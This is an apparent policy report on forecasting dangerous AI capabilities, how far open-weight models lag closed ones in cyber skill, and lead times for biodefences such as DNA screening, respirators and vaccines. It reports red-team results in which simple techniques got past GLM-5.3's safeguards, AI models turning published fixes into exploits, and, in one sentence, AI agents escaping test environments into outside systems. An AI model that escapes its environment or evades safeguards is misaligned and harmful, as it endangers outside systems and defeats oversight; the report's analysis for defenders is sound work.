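| B | 14 months away | 24% |
| C | 18 months away | 14% |
| D | 22 months away | 8% |
| E | 30 months away | 3% |

The middle forecast is 18 months and the average is just under 18. A hospital system that needs nine months to prepare, and reads only that a group of leading developers expects the capability in 18 months, may conclude that it can wait nine months before starting. But Company A expects the capability in five months, and by that forecast the hospital system should have started four months ago.

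Averaging the probabilities doesn't solve this. The average chance of a crossing within nine months is 26%, but the chance that at least one company crosses can't be lower than A's 82%, and it is about 90% if the five outcomes are independent. An aggregate for people preparing defences should therefore give the chance that at least one company will have crossed by each date. A median across companies describes the typical developer, which matters much less to them.

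Company A might object, with some reason, that the better aggregate exposes it. The published figure of 90% is close to A's private 82%, and competitors could probably guess which company is ahead because the Code covers so few. Its chairs assumed that the chapter would apply to roughly five to 15 companies, according to the statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. When one developer is far ahead, any figure that is useful to defenders will reveal something about that developer. The AI Office could publish a coarser version, such as that a crossing within nine months is more likely than not, which would be enough for the hospitals to get started.

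A collection every six months would also miss some changes. OpenAI went from its first High model in cybersecurity to possible Critical capability in about that time, so one collection could have come before the first event and the next after the second. The rules could require companies to report between rounds when their estimated date moves by more than, say, three months.

### Secrecy and competition

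Companies have good reasons to keep these forecasts secret. A predicted date can reveal when a large training run will finish or that a new method is working, and Anthropic withheld forecasts for its future models from METR's published review partly for that reason. The Code largely addresses this concern by having companies send their estimates to the AI Office in confidence and allowing them to give a range. But secrecy also keeps the estimates from the people outside government who would have to prepare. I think the most defensible compromise is for the AI Office to see every company's forecast and for outsiders to see a coarse, combined forecast.

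Competition law raises a separate concern because rivals who know when each other's products will arrive can coordinate without an agreement. Reporting forecasts to a regulator avoids most of this risk, but publishing a combined figure brings some of it back. US antitrust agencies used to treat surveys of health-care prices as safe if a third party ran them, at least five providers contributed, no provider accounted for more than a quarter of any figure, and the data were at least three months old. The agencies withdrew that guidance in 2023, and forecasts could not have met the age condition because they are about the future. The other conditions are still a reasonable starting point for designing a pool of forecasts.

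A combined forecast could also encourage racing, because a company that reads that somebody will probably cross a threshold within nine months may hurry. CADE reports that at the July meeting the AI Office insisted that companies use their clauses about less careful competitors only in exceptional circumstances. The AI Office could reduce the temptation to race by stating that a forecast of a rival's progress doesn't meet the conditions for using such a clause.

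### Late forecasts and mismatched tiers

A signatory has more to lose by predicting an early date than a late one. If it predicts that it will reach the next tier in six months, officials may ask why its protections aren't further along, and Measure 4.2 may require it to act. They have little reason to question a prediction of three years. Some companies may favor early dates instead, because a near date impresses investors. The two biases can't be relied on to cancel out.

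Fining companies for wrong dates would make this worse, since companies would be safest giving ranges wide enough to include everything. It would work better for the AI Office to compare old estimates with what happened, which it can do because it receives each version of a framework with a record of what changed. Suppose a company gave 10th percentile dates for crossing six thresholds, and three of the crossings came before those dates. If its forecasts were sound and the six outcomes independent, the chance of three or more such early crossings would be about 1.6%. The office would have good grounds to ask for a new method, or to assume an earlier date than the company's next estimate when making its own plans. However, one model can cross several thresholds at once, so the outcomes are not fully independent, and a single bad year should count for less than this calculation suggests.

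Scoring and pooling forecasts both require companies to forecast the same event, and at present they mostly don't, because each signatory defines its own tiers. The second draft called for tiers on "a fixed and comparable scale" where possible, but the final text requires only that they be measurable and based on capabilities. Martino Lena argues that the AI Office has little power over the definitions it enforces against, and proposes a public taxonomy that would make companies' choices visible without dictating them. In biology, GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that methods, baselines and reporting formats differ so much that evaluations are hard to compare.

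A taxonomy would help officials read the frameworks, but an average of "tier 2" dates would still be meaningless if one company's tier 2 is another's tier 3. To combine forecasts, the AI Office could ask every company about one specified result, such as the date by which it expects its best model to take over a particular simulated network without help. Companies would keep their own tiers for their own decisions. The office would have to replace the question whenever the test became too easy for the models, which took about eight months for the UK institute's cyber ranges.

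## The time between first crossing and wide availability

The adaptation buffer is the time between the first model to have a dangerous ability and wide availability of that ability. A company's forecast covers only when its own models will gain the ability. A hospital usually has longer to prepare, because most criminals can't make full use of the ability until it reaches a model they can run without the developer's safeguards. The end of the buffer is easier to predict than its start, because testers can examine the first model and estimate from past cases how soon cheaper or open-weight models will catch up.

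### Toner's argument for using the delay

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, proposed planning around this period. She was answering a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep dangerous models away from terrorists indefinitely by tracking chips, securing weights and building in safeguards.

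Toner agrees that misuse could be catastrophic but doubts that anyone can control access for more than a couple of years. Matching any fixed level of ability quickly gets cheaper, even as the cost of training the best model keeps rising. She compares this with an imaginary world in which building a nuclear weapon takes less and less uranium. Inspectors could start by watching a few large plants but would eventually have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

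She would rather use the delay to make attacks less harmful, for example by retraining the people who run critical infrastructure and building the best models' abilities into ordinary security software. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had already argued for reducing the harm expected from an ability once it has spread, because controlling its spread gets harder as the number of developers grows.

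Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can make it end later by keeping new models private for some months. Better forecasts of specific abilities make it start earlier, because Toner counts the buffer from when a dangerous ability is clearly coming, even if no model has it yet.

For defences outside the developer's control, the ready date becomes the crossing date plus the lag. In the running example, there is a 10% chance of a crossing within 8 months. If open-weight models follow four months later, a hospital system that accepts that risk needs its defence in 12 months, so it can start a nine-month project in three months. Without the lag, it should have started a month ago. It still needs the forecast, because if it waits for the first crossing to start, it will finish five months late.

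### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers usually measure the lag by taking an open-weight model's score and finding the first closed model that reached it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an Artificial Analysis index that combines many tests. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. Kimi was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, so the open-weight frontier was then 93 days behind. Other major releases that Raschka lists were 71 to 175 days behind when their weights came out.

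The research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged the frontier by an average of four months between January and May 2026. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. For cyberattack skills, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated a lag of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The institute's later *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concluded that the gap had broadly held. Epoch AI's estimate for cyber skills is six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

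| Measured by | Open-weight model | Skills tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best models since January | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
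| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 64 days at release |
| UK AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Cyber | About 5 months |

These estimates range from two to eight months. That range is much narrower than the forecast in the running example, where the middle 80% of crossing dates falls between 8 and about 40 months away, though it is still wide for something supposed to be predictable. The estimates count from a closed model's public release. Its developer had the ability earlier, so the full buffer is longer than the measured lag, but outsiders can't use the part that passes before they know about the model.

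An open-weight model isn't available to everyone on the day it comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about three trillion parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). At one byte each, they would take up three terabytes, far more than a home graphics card can hold, so most users have to rent computing power. But models small enough for consumer hardware reach the level of the best models within a year or less, according to a 2025 finding in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

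Renting access to a model can be cheap. UK AISI estimated that one long attempt to attack a simulated network cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with the DeepSeek model for the price of one with Claude, although the DeepSeek model didn't get as far into the network.

### Why a benchmark can give the wrong lag

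Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about two months behind. CAISI committed to its own tests in advance, kept some private, and found a lag of about eight months. *How far behind are open models?* reports a similar pattern across 17 benchmarks, with a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to tests they have seen, so defenders should give private tests more weight.

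A model can also lag by different amounts in different skills. When GLM-5.2 came out in June, CAISI found its general ability similar to a December 2025 model's and its cyber ability similar to a February 2026 model's. A planner who relied on the general lag would have expected that cyber ability two months later than it arrived.

By contrast, Kimi K3, Moonshot's July model, was only 95 days behind on Raschka's index but did much worse at writing attacks. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), testers gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The strongest models turned an average of 20 flaws into attacks that could run an intruder's commands, while Kimi K3 turned none into such attacks.

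The Decoder suggests that distillation (training one model on another's answers) may explain this. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced questions about attacks, so a company that copied Claude's answers would collect few examples of that skill. If this explanation is right, safeguards on a closed model also slow the spread of the dangerous ability to other models.

Moonshot then deliberately reduced its next model's hacking skill by removing cyberattack material from its training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how the company says it measured and cut the model's ability to write working attacks before releasing the weights.

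UK AISI's tests suggest that Kimi K3.1 Pro kept much of its skill at attacking networks after Moonshot removed some of it. The model performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a model from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the older ones. Its lag in attacking networks was therefore about five months, compared with two months on the general index. The removal may explain some of that difference, but Kimi K3 was already weak at attacks before Moonshot removed anything. Someone who downloads the weights can try to train the missing skill back in.

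### When the buffer gives no protection

The first company to have a dangerous capability may itself be the danger. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) describes cases in which AI agents, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, escaped from test environments and broke into outside systems. Hugging Face had no adaptation buffer against OpenAI's models. Toner limits her argument to misuse and is much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that people can't control. Protection against the first holder has to come from its own security and monitoring.

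The buffer can end on the day it begins if someone steals the model's weights. If the thieves publish them, everyone gets the ability at once. If a foreign intelligence service steals them and keeps them secret, its targets have no time to prepare, though most hospitals may still have months. A planner who relies on a five-month lag is therefore also relying on the developer to keep the weights secure.

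The period may also be too short, as Toner acknowledges. Infrastructure operators may be unable to change their security practices in time. A new technique may also suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, in which case the first crossing and wide availability could come on the same day. Defenders can allow for this by planning for the short end of the measured lags and by retesting old open-weight models whenever better tools for running them appear.

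### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from beginning to end by itself. Anthropic gave it to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing so they could find and fix flaws in critical software before attackers had a similar model. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, so a defender relying on the trend would have expected that ability in about November.

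A second company caught up within weeks. On 30 April the UK institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in two of ten attempts (Axios, *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*, 2026). Mythos Preview had done so in three of ten. On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos Preview, for general use. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, so the public still didn't have unrestricted access to this hacking ability.

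Open-weight models followed in the summer. Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot planned to publish by 27 July, completed the same 32-step attack once in ten attempts. On 14 August the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)).

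The delay did not produce strong safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. None of these techniques worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. They concluded in September that attackers now had access to models comparable to Mythos Preview.

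By their account, the buffer lasted four to five months. Epoch AI's cyber index suggests it lasted longer. If GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind at its August release, it matched the best closed models of early 2026, which preceded Mythos Preview. Kimi K3.1 Pro would then be a better candidate for the first open-weight model to equal Mythos Preview, and the buffer would have lasted about seven months. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which is a reason to prefer outside measurements. But an attacker can do damage with a model that doesn't match Mythos Preview on every test.

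### Finding flaws and repairing them

Fasano and colleagues report that the defenders in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 flaws. There appears to be no public record of how many have been repaired or how long the repairs took. To repair 10,000 in five months, the maintainers of the affected software would have had to fix nearly 70 a day between them. The count also doesn't show how much Mythos Preview added, because Epoch AI could not tell whether the model was much better in practice than earlier ones at finding flaws, as opposed to exploiting them.

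A security fix protects nobody until users install it, and publishing one can help attackers. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) studied the "patch gap", the time between a fix's publication and its arrival on users' computers. They tested the AI model GLM-5.3 on fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet shipped. The model worked out what each fix repaired and built working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. An attack could steal files and saved passwords from someone who had only loaded a web page.

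Lead time for a software repair therefore has to include installation. If a maintainer takes a week to write a fix and a hospital takes three months to install it, the lead time is more than three months. Once attackers can turn a fix into an attack with little effort, the months after the fix is published may be more dangerous than the months before, when few people knew about the flaw.

### The rise in attacks

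In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The rise began soon after Z.ai was due to publish GLM-5.3's weights, which fits the idea that the buffer before wide availability had ended.

October also brought so many disclosures of serious flaws that people began calling it "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) thinks more people and money are now going into repairs, and takes reports of overstretched response teams as a sign that the system is working. The number of disclosures is a poor measure of harm, because it can rise when defenders find more flaws.

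The timing can't establish that GLM-5.3 caused the rise in attacks. Some attackers may have used closed models, and better tools for running agents could have made older models more useful to them. Victims may also have reported more breaches because they were looking harder for them.

The rise in attacks doesn't show that Project Glasswing failed, because some of them may not have needed a model as capable as Mythos Preview. The programme looked for unknown flaws in critical software, while many of the victims may have lacked ordinary protections. Nobody can observe how many attacks there would have been without the programme.

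Defenders can already plan for another buffer. Astra has completed the UK institute's hardest simulated network, which neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could do. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, so if open-weight models remain four to seven months behind, one will match it between January and April 2027. A hospital that began a nine-month security project on the day of Astra's release would not finish until June.

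## Public biodefences and the expected arrival of AI uplift

Preparing a country for an engineered epidemic means passing laws, stockpiling supplies and cleaning the air in millions of buildings. Much of this takes longer than AI companies take to produce several new models, whereas a hospital can strengthen its computer security in months. The capability thresholds set by AI developers are the best public guide to how soon AI will give attackers real help.

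### Where the biological thresholds stand

Since mid-2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have both protected their best models as though those models could help a novice make a known weapon. Each company also has a higher threshold, mainly for help with new weapons, and as of November 2026 neither thinks its models have crossed it.

Anthropic calls its two thresholds CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a chemical or biological weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon of this kind. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, treats the model as CB-1 as a precaution but concludes that it falls short of CB-2. The model rarely had new ideas, showed poor strategic judgment and made mistakes that only an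 expert would catch.

These decisions are getting harder. When Anthropic made the same decision about Mythos 5 in June, it described the decision as "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card for the November model, Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the test teams' work without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model isn't at CB-2, but complains that outsiders don't know what score would have changed the answer. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* for Mythos 5.1 notes that Anthropic's decision depended heavily on labour-intensive tests, and such tests are hard to repeat for every new model.

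OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 and rates it High in biology, not Critical. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, doubts that it deserves the Critical rating but isn't confident. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump. The model scored about 61% on a virology troubleshooting test, against an expert baseline of about 22%.

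When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it diverted almost all biology questions to a weaker model as a safeguard. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the launch by weeks or months. An update in August cut the diversions by about 85%, but Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research.

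Company safeguards also have gaps, and public defences have to deal with whatever gets past them. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's biology classifiers did not run on its contractors' traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development (CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*).

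### When experts expected the help to arrive

The largest survey on the question is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), with responses from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments). Most of the experts expected the AI capabilities in the survey to arrive between 2030 and 2040. One of these capabilities was matching a top team of virologists on the troubleshooting test, which OpenAI's o3 did by April 2025, within months of the survey.

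A ministry that had relied on the 2030 date would have scheduled a four-year project to start in 2026, a year after the model passed the test. The forecasting error is a good reason to plan for earlier dates than the experts' median. It doesn't show that the danger arrived five years early, because a model can pass a written test without being able to enable an attack.

Most attackers would need a model without safeguards, so public defences can use the adaptation buffer. If open-weight models lag no further behind in biology than in general ability, models as good as those of mid-2025 were freely available by about March 2026. If so, any defence against novices making known agents is already late if it wasn't in place by then. The corresponding date for new agents is still ahead, so it is important to know which defences work against a pathogen nobody has seen before.

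### DNA synthesis screening

Laboratories order custom DNA from specialist companies for vaccines, diagnostic tests and basic research. A company that screens its orders compares each sequence with a database of dangerous ones and checks that the customer is genuine. A biologist then reviews anything suspicious.

Gene synthesis screening needs little research to get started and no manufacturing, because companies can install free screening software in weeks. Almost all of the lead time is regulatory. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium have promised to screen, and the consortium estimates that they have about 80% of the world's capacity, but a customer they turn away can try another company. Companies also vary in how well they keep their promises. In a test by researchers at MIT, 36 of 38 companies filled disguised orders that good screening should have caught.

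The United States nearly had a partial requirement to screen orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. An executive order in October 2023 called for a screening framework, and the White House science office published one six months later. From 26 April 2025, nearly 18 months after the order, buyers with federal research money were to use only companies that screened. Nine days later, a new executive order directed the office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a replacement. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a law that would require screening across the EU. The proposal still needed approval from the Parliament and the member states.

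A new screening rule covering one large market would probably take 18 to 30 months, including the time for companies to comply. Screening would then work only partly against unknown pathogens. Customer checks work whatever the sequence is, but software that recognises sequences resembling known dangers may miss others, and engineers must keep updating it because of AI design tools.

### Wastewater and metagenomic surveillance

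People shed viruses and bacteria into sewage, often before they see a doctor. Most wastewater programmes look for particular pathogens with a test designed for each. Metagenomic surveillance instead reads the genetic material of everything in the sample, so it can find a pathogen that nobody was looking for.

Early detection is valuable because outbreaks grow exponentially. If infections double every five days, finding an outbreak 20 days sooner means responding when it is a sixteenth of the size.

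Equipment for metagenomic wastewater monitoring is already on sale and needs little regulatory approval, but installing it takes longer. The US national wastewater system began in September 2020 and within about two years had more than 1,000 sampling sites covering roughly 40% of the population. It mostly runs targeted tests, so adding metagenomics requires more sequencing, more computing and people who can interpret the results. The remaining research problem is deciding when to raise an alarm, since human pathogens are a tiny part of what is in sewage. Health officials need to agree in advance which unfamiliar sequences are worth acting on.

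A national metagenomic network might take one to two years to install if sampling sites are already in place. It then needs continued funding, and the US administration's budget proposal for 2026 would have cut funding for the country's wastewater surveillance system from about $125 million a year to $25 million. A country that lets its network lapse has to go through the installation period again.

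### Stockpiled respirators

A respirator is a mask that seals against the face and filters out fine particles. The common disposable type, the N95, removes at least 95% of them in certification tests. It works against any airborne pathogen, known or unknown, as long as it fits and people wear it.

Most of the time needed to supply respirators goes into buying and making them. Research and regulation add almost no time, since agencies approved suitable products long ago. In early March 2020 the US national stockpile held about 12 million N95s, while officials estimated that a severe pandemic lasting a year would require 3.5 billion masks. The government had handed out most of its respirators during the 2009 influenza pandemic and never replaced them. 3M raised its American production from about 22 million a month in January 2020 to about 95 million by the end of the year, so even an emergency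 effort took 11 months to increase output fourfold.

Reusable respirators with replaceable filters would make the stockpile much smaller. To protect 50 million essential workers for six months, a government would need about 9 billion disposable masks at one per worker per day, or 50 million reusable respirators, which would cost $1.5 billion at $30 apiece. If contracts take three to six months, manufacturing six to 12 and distribution one or two, the lead time is about 10 to 20 months. The respirators should be distributed before the emergency so that workers such as nurses have them in the first week.

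### Cleaner indoor air and far-UVC light

Ventilation, filters and ultraviolet light reduce the amount of live virus that people breathe indoors, and none of them depends on knowing which virus it is. ASHRAE, an engineering society, took about six months to write a standard for controlling infectious aerosols, which it published in July 2023. The standard is voluntary unless a government or building owner adopts it.

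The quickest measures are portable air cleaners and better filters in existing ventilation systems. A school or an office can install them in weeks. A national programme might take three to 12 months, with most of that time spent on purchasing. Rebuilding ventilation systems takes years. GAO estimated in 2020 that 41% of American school districts needed to update or replace heating and ventilation systems in at least half of their schools.

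Far-UVC is ultraviolet light with a wavelength of around 222 nanometres. It damages microbes but barely penetrates human skin or eyes, so lamps can run while people are in the room. Eadie and colleagues (2022) found that five lamps in a room-sized chamber cut the level of an airborne bacterium by 98.4%, equivalent to about 184 extra air changes an hour. American guidelines call for 12 air changes an hour in hospital isolation rooms.

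Results from a chamber may not hold in a school, however. The lamps produce some ozone, which reacts with other chemicals in the air, and scientists have limited evidence on the effects of years of exposure. Nobody has firmly established how many infections the lamps prevent, either. A trial of an older kind of germicidal ultraviolet in four Australian aged-care homes, published in 2025, found no statistically clear fall in respiratory infections in its main analysis. Residents can catch a virus in places the lamps don't reach.

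Far-UVC has to pass through all four stages. Studies of safety and effectiveness might take two to four years, setting standards one or two, expanding the small lamp industry one or two, and installing the lamps one to three. Some of these stages could overlap, so the total might be four to eight years. A government could shorten that by paying for the studies now and promising to buy lamps if the results are good.

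### Vaccines and drugs

Development of a vaccine against an unknown pathogen can start only once scientists have its genetic sequence. Chinese scientists published the sequence of the Covid-19 virus on 11 January 2020, and Britain authorised the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine 326 days later, on 2 December, which was far faster than any earlier vaccine.

Those 326 days divide into four parts. It took 103 days to design the vaccine, prepare it and give it to the first volunteer, and another 95 to reach the large final trial. That trial took 105 days to produce its first result on effectiveness. The regulator's review then took 23 days, the shortest of the four parts, although regulators' requirements also shaped the trials.

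The 100 Days Mission aims to cut the whole period to 100 days. Britain proposed the goal to the G7 in 2021. The mission covers tests, treatments and vaccines, and CEPI, an international fund for epidemic vaccines, has led much of the vaccine work. Pfizer and BioNTech took more than 100 days just to reach their first volunteer, so working faster at each step won't be enough. The plan is to do some of the work before an outbreak, by developing prototype vaccines for each important family of viruses, keeping trial networks and factories ready, and agreeing with regulators what evidence they will accept.

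Rwanda's response to a 2024 Marburg virus outbreak shows the benefit of early work. Vaccination began nine days after the government declared the outbreak, because an experimental vaccine already existed. The vaccine was given in a trial, and there were only enough doses for health workers and other people at high risk.

Public preparation can also decline. In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 projects to develop mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million. The mRNA method, which Pfizer and BioNTech used for their COVID-19 vaccine, suits an unknown pathogen because manufacturers can change only the sequence and keep most of the process the same.

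A vaccine's lead time includes distribution after authorisation. More than a year after the first Covid-19 vaccine was authorised, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. Barnsley and colleagues (2024) estimated in *The Lancet Global Health* that a vaccine within 100 days would have prevented about 8.3 million more deaths by the end of 2021.

Drugs are usually slower unless an existing one works. British researchers found within five months that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths from severe Covid-19. American regulators authorised Pfizer's antiviral Paxlovid after 23 months, even though it built on earlier research into a related virus. A stockpiled drug or vaccine is available at once but is made for a known disease.

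AI may also help, and OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) is an action plan for using it in biological resilience. But AI would have to speed up trials and manufacturing to make a large difference to a vaccine like Moderna's for COVID-19, because the design was already fast. Moderna and its government partners settled on the vaccine's sequence in 2020, two days after the virus's sequence came out.

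### The lead times compared

The table lists these estimates. They are rough, except for the vaccine and drug figures, and they assume that a government decides now and provides the money.

| Defence | Lead time | Ready if started in December 2026 | Works against an unknown pathogen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory DNA synthesis screening in one large market | 18–30 months, mostly regulation | Mid-2028 to mid-2029 | Partly |
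| National metagenomic wastewater network | 12–24 months, mostly installation | Late 2027 to late 2028 | Yes, but it only gives warning |
| Reusable respirators for essential workers | 10–20 months, mostly manufacturing | October 2027 to August 2028 | Yes, if it is airborne |
| Better filters and portable air cleaners | 3–12 months, mostly purchasing and installation | March to December 2027 | Yes, if it is airborne |
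| Far-UVC in many public buildings | 4–8 years, with research first | 2030 to 2034 | Probably, if it is airborne |
| New vaccine, first authorisation | 100 days (goal) to 326 days (Covid-19) from the sequence | March to October 2027, if scientists had the sequence now | Yes, but only after it appears |
| New antiviral drug | About 23 months from the sequence (Paxlovid) | November 2028, if scientists had the sequence now | Yes, but only after it appears |

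No developer has published a probability distribution for the next biological threshold, so suppose that the running example applies, with a 10% chance of a crossing within 8 months and a median of 18 months. If wide availability follows four months after the crossing, a cautious government planning for the 8-month date would need its defences by December 2027. Filters would be ready by then, and so would respirators if the purchasing went well. The wastewater network would be ready only on its fastest schedule, and only just. A government planning for the median would have until October 2028, which is enough time for respirators but not for a screening law on a slow schedule. Far-UVC would not be ready by either date.

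Respirators and clean air also protect people during the months before a vaccine is ready. Even if the 100 Days Mission succeeds, an outbreak that doubles every week could double 14 times before the first vaccine is authorised, unless something else slows it.

### How far safeguards and screening would lower the risk

The median expert surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched the top team of virologists, which o3 later did.

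In another scenario, AI had enabled half of non-experts to make a known virus in a laboratory. The median expert put the risk in that case at 1.25%, but at 0.4% if AI models also had strong safeguards and the law required DNA companies to screen both customers and orders. Together, these protections would remove nearly nine-tenths of the 0.95 percentage points of risk that AI had added.

This estimate is more optimistic than it looks because it depends on two conditions that did not hold at the end of 2026. The first protection included a requirement that the most advanced models be closed, but open-weight models were only months behind. The second assumed screening laws in the major economies, but the American screening framework had stalled. The study also measured opinions about events with no close precedent. Planners can use it to see which protections informed people consider most useful,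 but the 0.4% does not measure their effect.

The institute has since surveyed a second group, of 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists, using a slightly wider definition of an outbreak that also counted one causing $1 trillion of damage. The median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%. After learning the result of a laboratory trial, 65 of them answered again, and their median fell to 0.2%. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that 26 of the 65 lowered their forecasts, 30 kept them and nine raised them. The paper gives no new figure for the effect of safeguards and screening.

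### Is laboratory skill the bottleneck?

That trial is the strongest evidence for people who think the urgency is overstated. They argue that an attacker lacks laboratory skill more than information. Much of that skill is tacit, meaning people learn it through practice and can't easily write it down. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2025) on biological thresholds makes the related point that someone with the information may still need a laboratory and dangerous materials.

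In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, tested whether AI models help novices do basic laboratory work. It gave 153 novices eight weeks and the materials for a series of tasks, and randomly assigned them to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Some of the models had their biology safeguards removed. In the AI group, 5.2% (about four people) completed all three main tasks, compared with 6.6% (about five people) in the internet-only group.

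Forecasters had expected much more from the AI group. Their median prediction was 27%, and superforecasters came closest with 16%. Virologists, who knew the most about laboratory work, overestimated the novices the most, with a median of 40%, which is a problem for anyone relying on expert opinion to set a date.

People who are more worried reply that the trial was too small to settle the matter. If AI had doubled the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial with 153 people would have failed to detect it at least seven times in ten. Active Site reported that the AI group did somewhat better on four of five tasks. Its pooled estimate was a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with an uncertainty range from a moderate decrease to more than a doubling.

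They also cite newer experiments. In December 2025 OpenAI and Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity company, reported that changes proposed by GPT-5 had made a standard, harmless cloning procedure 79 times as efficient when scientists tried them. In Anthropic's September exercise, pairs of biologists and AI specialists planned a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of general biologists from those of plant disease specialists, and seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

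Neither experiment directly addresses the sceptics' doubts, because the first relied on trained scientists in the lab and the second produced only plans. They suggest that AI can give skilled people abilities from a neighbouring field, which is more relevant to the higher threshold than to novices. The Active Site trial remains the better evidence about novices, but its models were more than a year old by late 2026. Forecasters who knew its result expected 7% of participants with AI to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. If 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without in a repeat, their median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise to 0.7%.

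Experts in a discussion published by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) accepted that tacit knowledge makes uplift hard to measure. Many were still confident that layered defences, including screening, could reduce the risk now. A planner who sides with the sceptics should choose later dates, but the slowest defences would still need an early start. Someone who expects no serious danger before 2032 would still need to start between 2024 and 2028 on a far-UVC programme that takes four to eight years.

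### Defences that also work against natural outbreaks

Some advocates of biodefence prefer to make the case for it without relying on the argument about AI. Marani and colleagues (2021) estimated the chance of a natural pandemic as severe as Covid-19 at about 2% a year, several times the forecasters' figure for a human-caused epidemic. The International Monetary Fund estimated that Covid-19 cost the world about $13.8 trillion in lost output. Multiplying these estimates gives an expected loss of about $276 billion a year, so defences that reduced the damage by 1% would be worth about $2.8 billion a year even if nobody ever misused AI.

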